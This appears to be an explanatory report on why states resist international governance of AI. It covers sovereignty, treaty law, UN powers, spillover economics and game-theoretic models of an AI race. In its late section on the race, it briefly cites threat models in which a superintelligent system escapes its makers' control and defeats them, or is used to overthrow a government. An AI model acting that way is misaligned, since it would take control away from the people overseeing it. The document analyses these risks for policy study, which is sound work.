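# Global risks and national governments: why international governance of AI meets political resistance

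## States, jurisdiction and global governance

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by states to agree on rules for AI systems whose effects cross borders, and to check that other states follow them. Biotechnology creates a similar need, since a virus that escapes from a laboratory in one country can infect people in every other. Governing either technology internationally is difficult because about 200 separate states hold nearly all the power to make and enforce law, and no authority stands above them. Much of the political dispute over AI institutions also concerns a few legal terms that speakers use loosely, especially "sovereignty" and "global governance".

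### Sovereignty and consent

Sovereignty is a state's claim to final authority over its territory, subject only to rules it has accepted. No province, company or church inside the border can overrule the state, and no other state may give it orders. Although China is far more powerful than Iceland, the two are equally sovereign in law, so China generally needs Iceland's agreement before a new rule applies to Iceland.

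That agreement is usually a treaty, a written text intended to be legally binding between states. Governments normally consent in two steps. A representative signs the treaty, and the state later ratifies it, formally accepting its duties, often after a vote in parliament. The second step can fail. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions, in 1996, but the Senate rejected ratification in 1999 and the country has never joined.

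The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) is the standard code of treaty law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Under Article 27, a party to a treaty cannot use its domestic law to justify a breach. The United States never ratified the Convention, though it treats much of the content as law. Many treaties also let a member leave after a period of notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

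Some international law binds states that never explicitly agreed to it. Customary international law consists of practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required, and it binds a state unless that state objected persistently while the rule was forming. A few rules, such as the prohibitions of genocide and slavery, bind even persistent objectors. But custom requires settled practice, and there is hardly any for advanced AI, so new limits on the technology would almost certainly have to come from explicit agreement.

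### Making a rule and enforcing it

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules for people and acts. Lawyers distinguish making rules from enforcing them because the limits on the two powers are so different. The classic case began in 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople. France objected that Turkey had no right to try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In 1927 the judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

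States later changed the rule for collisions at sea by treaty, but the distinction the court drew is still the starting point. A state may apply its law to much conduct abroad, but it may not send its police, inspectors or bailiffs onto another state's territory without permission. So a state can have a valid law and no means of enforcing it against the person who broke it. In 2018, for example, the United States indicted twelve Russian military intelligence officers for hacking during the 2016 election. Russia's constitution bars the extradition of its citizens, and Russia has not handed them over.

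States can claim the power to make rules on several grounds, and these grounds can overlap. Suppose a company in country A trains an AI model, and a citizen of country B, working from country C, uses it for a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals in country D.

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens on its soil. A can regulate the training, and C can prosecute the attacker for what he did in the flat. D has a territorial claim too, because the crime was completed there.
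- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so B can prosecute the attacker even if he never goes home. Some states also claim jurisdiction when the victim is one of their nationals, which is more controversial.
- **Effects at home.** D may want to regulate the company in A, which did nothing in D at all. The argument is that conduct abroad had substantial effects inside D. An American appeals court made this argument famous in the *Alcoa* case of 1945, when it applied United States competition law to a cartel agreement that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad, on the ground that they meant to affect American imports and did. European courts use a comparable test in competition cases.
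- **Protection of vital interests.** A state may punish acts abroad that threaten its basic functions, even before any harm arrives. Counterfeiting its currency, forging its passports and spying on it are the traditional examples. How much further the list extends is a matter of dispute, and a government worried about AI would have an obvious motive to stretch it.

For a few crimes, piracy among them, any state may prosecute anyone. Reckless AI development is not one of them.

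In this case all four countries can lawfully claim jurisdiction over some part of what happened, but D, where the hospitals were wrecked, can do little on its own. It can fine the company if the company has assets or customers there. It can also bar the model from its market, but this does the company little harm unless D is large. For anything else it has to ask A, B or C for help. Broad claims of jurisdiction also provoke resistance. Since 1996, European Union law has forbidden European firms to comply with certain American sanctions on trade with third countries, which leaves a firm active in both markets under contradictory orders.

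### From world government to ordinary cooperation

Critics and supporters of international rules for AI often talk past each other because they have different arrangements in mind. Four are worth separating.

A world government would hold final authority over states, have its own means of enforcement, and give states no right to leave. None exists, and President Donald Trump, the most prominent critic of international bodies, agrees. "There is no global government," he told the United Nations (UN) in September 2026, according to Republic World's *‘No Global Government, No Global Taxes’*.

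An international organisation is a standing body that states create by agreement. Some of these bodies can bind their members, and the European Union does so more than any other. Its regulations apply directly as law in 27 countries, and on most subjects a majority of member governments can outvote the rest, who must then comply. The members transferred this power to the Union by treaty. Such a transfer of a defined power is called delegation. Members can take the power back by leaving, as Britain did in 2020, and the Union relies on national police and courts to carry out most of its law.

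Weaker forms of delegation are more common. For instance, when the World Health Organization adopts health regulations, they take effect for every member that does not reject them within a set period.

Delegation can also lead to disputes about who has consented. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences, and it claims jurisdiction over such crimes on a member's territory even when the suspect comes from a country that never joined. Its defenders argue that the member could have tried the suspect itself, because the crime took place on its territory, and has merely delegated that power to the court. The United States is not a member, and Trump called the court an "anti-American tribunal with no jurisdiction over us" in the speech that Republic World covered. Both sides can appeal to consent, since the member state gave it and the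 suspect's state did not. An AI institution would face the same objection if it claimed authority over foreign companies because they sell in member countries.

Governments use non-binding forums to compare policies and sometimes issue recommendations. In the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, for example, member governments share research and work out common positions on AI, but none of them has to adopt the results.

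Governments can cooperate on AI in ordinary ways without an international institution. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers of the two countries said they intended to work more closely together on AI and high-performance computing. Rivals can cooperate too. In the same month that Trump denounced international control of AI, he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for the United States and China to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents, as The Irish Times reported.

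The phrase "global governance" has two meanings. Scholars use it for the rules, bodies and practices that coordinate states in the absence of a world government. In that sense the hotline, which Washington agreed to, is already a small piece of global governance. Critics use the phrase for central control over nations. Both meanings came up at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework". Here the phrase has the scholars' meaning unless a critic is speaking.

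The critics' usage may have some justification, though. Kratsios was complaining about drift, and institutions do grow. The European Union started in the 1950s with authority over coal and steel in six countries.

### What the United Nations can require

The UN contains both a forum, the General Assembly, and a body with binding powers. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly. The Assembly may discuss and recommend almost anything, but its resolutions do not oblige states to change their laws or conduct. Its binding decisions concern the organisation itself, chiefly the budget and how much each member must pay towards it. A member that falls two full years behind on its payments can lose its vote. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, based on a draft led by the United States. It was adopted without a vote and created no legal duties.

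Recommendations by the UN General Assembly can still lead to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not a treaty, but much of its content became binding through two treaties that the Assembly adopted in 1966. These treaties took effect in 1976, once enough states had ratified them, and they bind only the states that ratify them.

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and under Article 25 of the UN Charter all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise the use of force. It has occasionally set general rules as well as responding to particular crises. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This is about as close as the world has come to central legislation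 on a dangerous technology, and some governments objected at the time that fifteen countries should not legislate for everyone.

The Council would probably have the legal power to do the same for AI if it found a threat to peace. But such a decision needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Irish Times describes China as the only major player in AI development outside the United States. The two countries whose companies matter most in AI can therefore each block any AI rule the Council might impose on them, while most other countries have no such protection.

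Enforcement has the same weakness. The Security Council has no army and depends on members to apply its sanctions and supply its troops. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, and if the losing state does not comply, the winner must turn to the Council. Nicaragua won a judgment against the United States in 1986 over American support for armed rebels. It then asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

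The veto may help explain why harsh American criticism of the UN has not led the United States to leave. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026), Esther Brimmer, a former American official for international organisations, judged that the United States did not seem ready to leave entirely. A permanent member that left would lose its power to block Security Council decisions and gain little freedom it lacks now.

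### Treaties and voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment, such as a political declaration, has no legal force. If a state breaks a treaty, other parties may demand reparation, take proportionate countermeasures or, where the treaty provides for it, go to a tribunal. If a state breaks a political declaration, the others can object but have no legal remedy. But a declaration needs no ratification, so governments can finish one in weeks and agree to terms that their parliaments would not approve.

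Whether an international agreement is legally binding is a poor guide to its practical effect. In 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 European states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which they deliberately chose not to make a treaty. Dissidents in Eastern Europe spent the next decade pressing their governments to comply with its human rights provisions. A binding treaty, meanwhile, can contain weak commitments. Parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change are legally required to submit national emissions targets but not to meet them.

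States often approach a hard subject through a framework convention, a binding treaty that sets out general duties and a procedure and leaves the demanding details to later agreements. Climate negotiators did this in 1992. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that countries should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, The Irish Times reported. However, a state can join the framework and then refuse every later agreement that would burden it.

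On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Their text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is not binding and creates no agency, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). A day later, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Why do governments resist an international authority over a danger they share, and under what conditions have they accepted one?

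## What the mismatch between global problems and national governments is

Trump and the 22 leaders disagree about which level of government should decide how to handle a danger that crosses borders. Economists have debated the same question within countries for more than half a century, mostly about schools, sewers and air pollution. They have described precisely what goes wrong when a problem extends beyond the territory of the government in charge of it.

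### Who decides, who pays and who benefits

The American economist Mancur Olson named the rule of fiscal equivalence in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). Under this rule, as Feld explains in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, the same people should benefit from a public service, pay for it and decide on it. A town that lights its own streets comes close. Its residents use the lamps, pay for them and elect the council that buys them, so the council has good reason to buy about the right number.

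The rule can fail because a government is too small. A town that pipes raw sewage into a river saves the cost of treatment, and the people downstream have no vote there. The rule can also fail because a government is so large that people who neither gain nor pay have a say. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, concluded that towns should provide local goods and nations national ones, with the residents of each "benefit area" setting and paying for the budget.

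Wallace Oates, another American economist, formalised the danger of governing at too large a scale in his 1972 "decentralisation theorem". If a service affects only the area that provides it and central provision saves no money, letting each area choose its own level is at least as good as imposing one level on all of them, and better if their residents want different levels. The loss from uniformity can be large. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) describes a study by Dinan and colleagues of a uniform American standard for certain contaminants in drinking water. Treatment costs far less per household in large systems than in small ones. On balance, households on the smallest systems lost $650 or more a year, and only those on the very largest systems gained.

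The mismatch between global problems and national governments is the gap between the area a problem affects and the area over which any one authority can act. It is a failure of fiscal equivalence on a global scale.

### The share-of-harm calculation

Suppose a state can take a precaution, such as strict inspections of its laboratories, that costs $20 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm worldwide. (Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster counts as $100 billion.) The world would be $80 billion better off. But a state that bears 10% of the harm gains only $10 billion and pays $20 billion, so it declines. It acts alone only if it bears more than 20% of the harm.

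A self-interested state that bears share *s* of a harm *H* will pay a cost *C* to prevent it only when *s* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the state bears 1% of the harm, it will take a precaution only if each dollar spent prevents more than $100 of harm worldwide. A government that declines is doing what its citizens would want if they cared only about themselves. The other countries, which bear the rest of the harm, would like the precaution but have no jurisdiction over the laboratories.

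A state that bears a large enough share of the harm will act anyway. If it bears 25% of a $100 billion harm, it spends $20 billion to save itself $25 billion, and everyone else receives $75 billion of protection free. Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small".

The calculation also shows that the mismatch can't explain every failure to act. If the expected harm were $1 trillion, the state with a 10% share would gain $100 billion from spending $20 billion. If its government still did nothing, it would have some other reason, perhaps doubt about the risk or little concern for what happens after the next election. National self-interest should therefore justify a lot of precaution against the very worst dangers. It won't justify everything worth doing, though, since this state would spend no more than $100 billion, while a world government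 might spend up to $1 trillion.

### Problems that look like a mismatch

Environmental scholars, including Oran Young and Carl Folke, use a broader idea called institutional fit. An institution can fit a problem badly in area, speed or function. In a fishery, for example, the fish may swim beyond the waters the ministry controls. The stock may collapse within months while the ministry revises its quotas once a year. Or the ministry may control fishing boats when the cause of decline is farm runoff, which another department handles. The mismatch discussed here is only the misfit in area.

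How quickly governments can adapt still matters, because a boundary that suits a problem today may not suit it in ten years. *Adaptive Federalism*, a law review article on American environmental policy, criticizes attempts to match each problem permanently to one level of government for this reason, and recommends keeping several regulatory options available instead. AI changes faster than most environmental problems do, so the criticism probably applies even more to AI.

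A simple way to tell a mismatch from other kinds of failure is to imagine a single government with authority over everyone affected and the same knowledge, values and officials that governments have now. If that government would act no differently, the size of existing governments is not the problem.

Slow lawmaking usually fails this test. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and there is no reason to expect a bigger legislature to be quicker. Weak enforcement often fails it too, as when a country bans a practice but doesn't inspect for compliance. Weak enforcement passes the test when the offender is abroad, like the Russian officers whom the United States indicted, because a government covering both countries could arrest them.

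The mismatch explains only part of governments' lack of expertise. A ministry that cannot hire people who understand AI has a staffing problem. But the mismatch also affects research funding, because a discovery about how to control a danger helps every country, while each government counts only its own benefit when it decides how much to spend. Oates gives this as a reason for central governments to pay for environmental science even where local governments set the standards.

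Disagreement about values is a separate problem from failure to coordinate. A government may accept a risky line of research because it puts a very high value on new medicines. The $100 billion figure is then in dispute, because it depends on how people weigh avoiding a disease against gaining a treatment. An international body could overrule that government, but it would be taking a side in the disagreement.

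These failures overlap in practice. A government that bears only a small share of a harm has little reason to hire inspectors or pass a law quickly, so delay and lax enforcement can be symptoms of a mismatch. The test works only if one asks why the government is slow.

### Five cases

When a stream floods a town, the town and its national government can build a levee. The people who pay for it are roughly the people it keeps dry, so there is no mismatch. If climate change has made floods more frequent, the cause is global, but the levee is still a local matter. Whether there is a mismatch therefore depends on the particular precaution, since a topic such as "flooding" can include some precautions with a mismatch and others without one.

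When factories upstream pollute a river, the damage falls on the country downstream, which cannot regulate them. This mismatch is limited to the countries on the river. Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, measured the effect among American states that the federal government had authorised to run their own water pollution programmes. Free riding worsened water quality downstream of these states by 4%, at a cost of about $17 million a year. The remedy depends on the direction of flow. Oates points out that two states on the same lake can each promise to pollute less, whereas an upstream state gains nothing from cleaning up unless somebody compensates it.

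**Greenhouse gases** are the purest case of this mismatch. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from Poland or Peru. The damage differs greatly from place to place, but everywhere it depends on total global emissions, which no single government controls.

**An engineered pandemic.** If a virus engineered to spread easily escapes, the country where it escapes will probably suffer first, and may suffer more than its share of the world's population would suggest, but most of the victims will live elsewhere. A country with 1% of the world's people might bear 2% or 3% of the harm, far below the 20% threshold. The mismatch is therefore close to global, though countries can reduce it somewhat by protecting themselves with measures such as vaccines and early detection.

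An AI product from a foreign company does not always create a serious mismatch between global problems and national governments. Suppose a company in one country sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers in a second country use it even though it marks down qualified women. The second country can fine the employers, forbid them to use the software, or require the seller to hand over test results before any sale. If the seller refuses and leaves the market, the country loses a product, but its job applicants are still protected.

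### From mismatch to institution

Advocates often move quickly from "this is a global problem" to "this needs a global institution". Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The harm crosses borders.
2. No state can prevent it alone.
3. States acting separately will do too little to prevent it.
4. An international institution would do better, at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, states have good reason to create the institution. European law has a similar test called subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to handle them. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, as Oates quotes it, the Union may act "only and insofar as" its members cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. An advocate of the larger body therefore has to show both that national governments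 are failing and that the larger body would succeed.

**The harm crosses borders.** Nearly everything crosses borders to some degree, so this premise proves little unless we know how much of the harm does. Oates thought that purely global pollution was rare and could name only two important examples, climate change and ozone depletion. In his account, harm more commonly falls partly at home and partly on neighbouring countries. The words "insofar as" in the treaty would allow an international body to deal with a dangerous pathogen that could spread abroad, but would leave the safety of the laboratory's staff to the country that employs them. The objection therefore narrows an international institution's remit, but doesn't remove the need for one to deal with pandemics or greenhouse gases.

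The strongest objection to the premise that no state can prevent a global harm alone is that a powerful state can often prevent much of it, and others may follow. California introduced emissions standards for cars in 1967, and they became the basis of later federal standards. In frontier AI, the United States and China could between them control most of the risk at present, if the companies that matter are as concentrated in those two countries as press accounts suggest. That would require an agreement between two governments rather than a world body. The premise still holds for nearly every other country, and it becomes more generally true as a dangerous capability gets cheaper and more states acquire it.

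**States acting separately will do too little.** Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent her career gathering evidence against a strong version of this claim. According to the standard theory of collective action, nobody makes sacrifices for a common good unless an outside authority forces them. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) cited field studies and laboratory experiments that had found a surprisingly large number of small and medium-sized groups that do cooperate, especially where people can build a reputation for keeping their word. She also doubted that the benefits of cutting emissions were only global. A family that insulates its house has lower bills, and a city that reduces traffic has cleaner air. In the share-of-harm calculation, these local benefits add to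 the state's share of the global gain, and they may be enough to persuade it to act.

Ostrom's alternative was polycentric governance, a system with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". The definition comes from a 1961 paper on American cities, where reformers saw dozens of overlapping local governments as chaos and wanted to merge them. Ostrom and her colleagues then compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods and never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to citizens. For climate change, she pointed to the European carbon market, a trading scheme among ten American states, and more than 1,000 American mayors who had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels.

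These findings may not fully carry over to states and catastrophic risks. Neighbours who share a forest can see who is cutting trees, and the police study concerned a service whose benefits stay in the neighbourhood. Ostrom conceded that the global commons is far larger than the commons she had studied, and that the efforts she listed had not yet greatly reduced world emissions, which have risen since. She called an international treaty a major step that leaders should take as soon as they could agree, and argued against doing nothing in the meantime.

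American states provide another test. When the Reagan administration handed them more environmental responsibility in the 1980s, researchers found no general decline in environmental quality or pollution control spending, and some measures improved. Many people had expected a "race to the bottom", in which states would relax their environmental rules to compete for industry. In a survey that Oates cites, 88% of state environmental officials said that worries about losing industry did affect decisions in their state. States did less well where the benefits went mainly to outsiders. They tended to spend less, relative to the federal government, on endangered species that needed large habitats or stood in the way of development. Together with the 4% decline in river quality, this suggests that premise 3 is true in a modest form: governments do something about harm that falls on others, but less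 than they should.

**An institution would do better, at an acceptable cost.** This is the weakest premise, because states' failure is no evidence that an institution would succeed. Ostrom describes problems with the Clean Development Mechanism, which the Kyoto climate treaty created to reward emission cuts in developing countries. Almost 30% of the credits came from destroying a single gas, a by-product of making refrigerants. Manufacturers could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, and some appear to have begun making the gas to be paid for destroying it. A review of 93 randomly chosen projects found that in most cases the consultants who certified them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Ostrom lists these among the problems of having many actors at many levels, but they count at least as much against central schemes,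 since a global treaty set up this one.

Formal powers don't guarantee success either. In 1961 four American states and the federal government created the Delaware River Basin Commission, with broad authority over water quality. Its area matched the problem well, but according to Oates, its members never looked beyond their local interests. The jurisdictions around Chesapeake Bay did better with a voluntary agreement after 1987, and water quality visibly improved.

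Economists also disagree, even in theory, about when centralisation is better. Banzhaf and Chupp's *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers* compares regulation of American air pollution by local governments that ignore the damage they do to others with regulation by a central government that ignores local differences. In their model, the better choice depends heavily on how fast the cost of cutting pollution rises as the cuts get deeper. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that larger spillovers can sometimes weaken the case for centralisation rather than strengthen it. If local governments already spend more than a central one would, a larger spillover lets each area's residents benefit more from what the others provide.

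The alternatives deserve the same suspicion. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance*, identify critical gaps in the research and note that people often assume polycentric systems work. One supposed advantage of having many governments is that they try different policies and copy what succeeds, but Shobe (2020), in *Emerging Issues in Decentralized Resource Governance*, concludes that this has not proved a successful model of local policy innovation. A fair test of premise 4 compares how an institution would really operate with how national governments really do, separately for each power the institution would hold. If citizens could not hold the institution to account, that would count against it.

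### Coordination without a central authority

The mismatch means that governments need to coordinate. They coordinate when each changes its conduct in exchange for, or in light of, what the others do. A central authority goes further because it can make decisions that bind a member that disagrees.

The state that declined the $20 billion precaution would gain only $10 billion from it, leaving the state $10 billion short. The other countries would together gain $90 billion. If they pay the state any sum between $10 billion and $90 billion, everyone is better off and no government gives up any authority. Economists call this a Coasean bargain, after Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that the parties to such a problem can often settle it by negotiation.

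Bargains of this kind have limits because the state knows better than anyone what its precaution costs and has a reason to exaggerate. Morduch and Klibanoff (1994), in *Decentralization, Externalities, and Efficiency*, analysed voluntary coordination where each party has private information and is free to walk away. They found that the parties can reach an efficient outcome only when the external effects are relatively large, and that in some cases coordination brings no improvement. This gives some hope for bargains over catastrophic risks, which have enormous effects on other countries, but less for bargains over smaller harms.

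Governments can also agree on a shared limit and let each member decide how to meet it. In 1990 the United States Congress created a commission for north-eastern states whose ozone pollution drifted across state lines. The region was too small, because some of the cheapest cuts were in states outside it, at less than a tenth of the cost of cuts inside. A larger group of states then agreed on a total for each state's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone. Each state decided how to distribute its allowances, and companies could trade them. Oates reports that early results for 1999 showed cuts well beyond the required level. But these states were under a federal government that could have imposed something worse, and sovereign countries have no such government above them.

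Now suppose that ten states each bear 10% of the harm, and that each can take its own $20 billion precaution, which would prevent another $100 billion of harm worldwide. Acting separately, none of them takes it. If all ten do, each pays $20 billion and avoids $100 billion of harm. They could promise one another to act, but a state that secretly breaks its promise saves $20 billion and loses only $10 billion, so each has a reason to cheat and to worry that the others will. To deal with this, they might admit one another's inspectors and agree that everyone may withdraw if anyone is caught cheating. They need a body with the power to overrule its members only if measures like these are not enough.

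## How much international cooperation a global risk needs

The cooperation a global risk needs ranges from none, when one country can remove the danger for everyone, to full participation, when a single country outside an agreement can undo the work of the others. Where a risk falls in this range depends mostly on how countries' efforts combine and how many actors could cause the harm. It also depends on how dangerous governments believe the risk to be.

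### How national efforts combine

A global public good is something that benefits all countries whether or not they contributed to it, such as the absence of a pandemic. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of all contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines whether the town behind it floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) used a similar classification for the problems that states share, and added cases in which states must agree not to do something.

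Some goods need only one capable country to provide them, which Barrett calls a single best effort. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, one successful mission to deflect it would protect everybody. For a country with the rockets, protecting itself would probably justify the cost. Even so, Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of *Why Cooperate?* that the world tends to get too little of these goods, because leaders would rather let another capable country pay. Only the few capable countries need to agree on who pays.

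Polio eradication is a weakest-link good. As long as the virus circulates anywhere it can return elsewhere, so every country has to take part. This gives countries a good incentive to cooperate. A country that wants the disease gone can't leave the work to others, because its own failure would spoil the result. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this reasoning in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Their experiments strongly confirmed that free riding is least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

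Weakest-link efforts more often fail because a government can't do its part. A government fighting a civil war may be unable to vaccinate children in territory it doesn't hold, and a treaty obligation won't change that. According to Anomaly, Barrett suggests that a stable community of states might itself count as a collective good. On this view, rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for clinics in poor ones.

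Slowing climate change requires many countries to cut emissions. Small emitters such as Monaco can stay out without much effect, but large ones can't, and each is tempted to leave the cuts to the others. The Kyoto Protocol applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries, which left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. The ozone treaty, which threatened outsiders with trade sanctions, was more successful, though Anomaly adds that cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals made it much easier to agree on.

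Mutual restraint means agreeing on what states ought not to do, and it has to include every state that could do it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, although both would have been safer and richer with fewer. They kept building because each feared that the other would. Restraint is easier when each side can see what the other is doing, and when a state that cheats can't gain a decisive lead before the others react.

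### Counting the actors

Suppose that every actor able to cause a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With two actors, the chance that neither causes one in a given year is 0.99², or about 98%. With 20 actors, the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Over ten years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to about 82% with two actors and 13% with 20.

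Limiting how many actors have a dangerous capability can matter as much as making each one careful. Twenty actors would each have to cut their yearly risk of causing a catastrophe to 0.1% to be as safe together as two actors with a 1% risk each.

Now suppose that 19 of the 20 manage this and one refuses. If the holdout's risk stays at 1%, the total yearly risk is just under 3% instead of 2%, which is disappointing but not disastrous. If the holdout's risk is 10%, the total is nearly 12%, and almost all of it comes from the holdout. So the same danger resembles a combined-effort problem when everyone is about equally careful, but a weakest-link problem when one actor is far worse than the rest. Inspectors should then spend their time finding the worst actor rather than pressing the average one to improve.

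This result depends heavily on the assumption that the actors fail independently. If all 20 relied on the same flawed safety method, they might fail together or not at all, and in the extreme case the total risk would stay at 1% however many actors there were. AI developers do copy one another's methods, which probably makes the calculation overstate how much extra developers add to the risk. But extra rivals can also make each developer less careful, which may make the calculation understate the increase.

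### Two versions of a race

Two states can each race to build a more powerful AI system, or hold back until they know how to control it. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the value of the outcome to state A and the second is its value to state B. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

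If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, and B does the same, so they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Barrett (1999) wrote that when states play this game, the prisoner's dilemma, only once, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". A promise to hold back isn't enough by itself, as with the ten states and their $20 billion precautions.

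If both governments come to believe that a state racing alone might well have an accident that ruins its victory, the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. But if B races, A still prefers to race. Both holding back and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 1 + 2*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2 + 0.5*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds.

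The situations in the two tables require different institutions. In the first, somebody has to impose and maintain penalties or rewards that change the payoffs. A trade sanction that lowered a lone racer's payoff by 1.5 would turn the first table into the second, though trust would still be necessary. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) similarly concludes from simple theory that linking trade to the supply of a global public good can at best turn the problem into a coordination game. In the second table, nobody wants to cheat a partner who is holding back, so an institution mainly has to provide reassurance and may not need the power to punish. It can reassure through inspections, advance notice of large projects and a channel for asking awkward questions.

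Two governments may also disagree about the payoffs. If A expects 4 from racing alone while B expects 2.5, A will race, and B, knowing this, will race too. Inspectors could only confirm that both were racing, which both governments would already know. A joint scientific assessment that convinced A of the danger would help more, provided the danger was real. If the danger was small, both states would give up medicines and economic growth for little added safety.

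A still greater danger could make trust unnecessary. If racing together were worth only 0.5, each state would hold back whatever the other did, and they would hardly need an agreement. But the second table overstates the payoff from holding back alone, because an accident in the racing state could also hurt the state that held back. If being left behind were worth 0.5 instead of 1, A would need to be 75% confident that B would hold back.

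### Which version describes AI

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma like the one in the second table. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that escaped control could defeat its makers, and whoever controlled a working one could overthrow the government at home. Given these dangers, both sides should prefer mutual restraint.

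In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still work. However, the one-in-nine figure depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10 and a lone victory at 2, and a president who expected to control the technology would choose other numbers.

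A government that cares only about survival might still race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will then build. An agreement that brought the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision.

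*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion and treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while the other continues always becomes less secure. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so the model can't show whether fear of one would hold states back. The defence for leaving it out is that leaders see domination by a rival as an immediate threat and loss of control as a distant one. That may well describe what many leaders believe now, but those beliefs can change.

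### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

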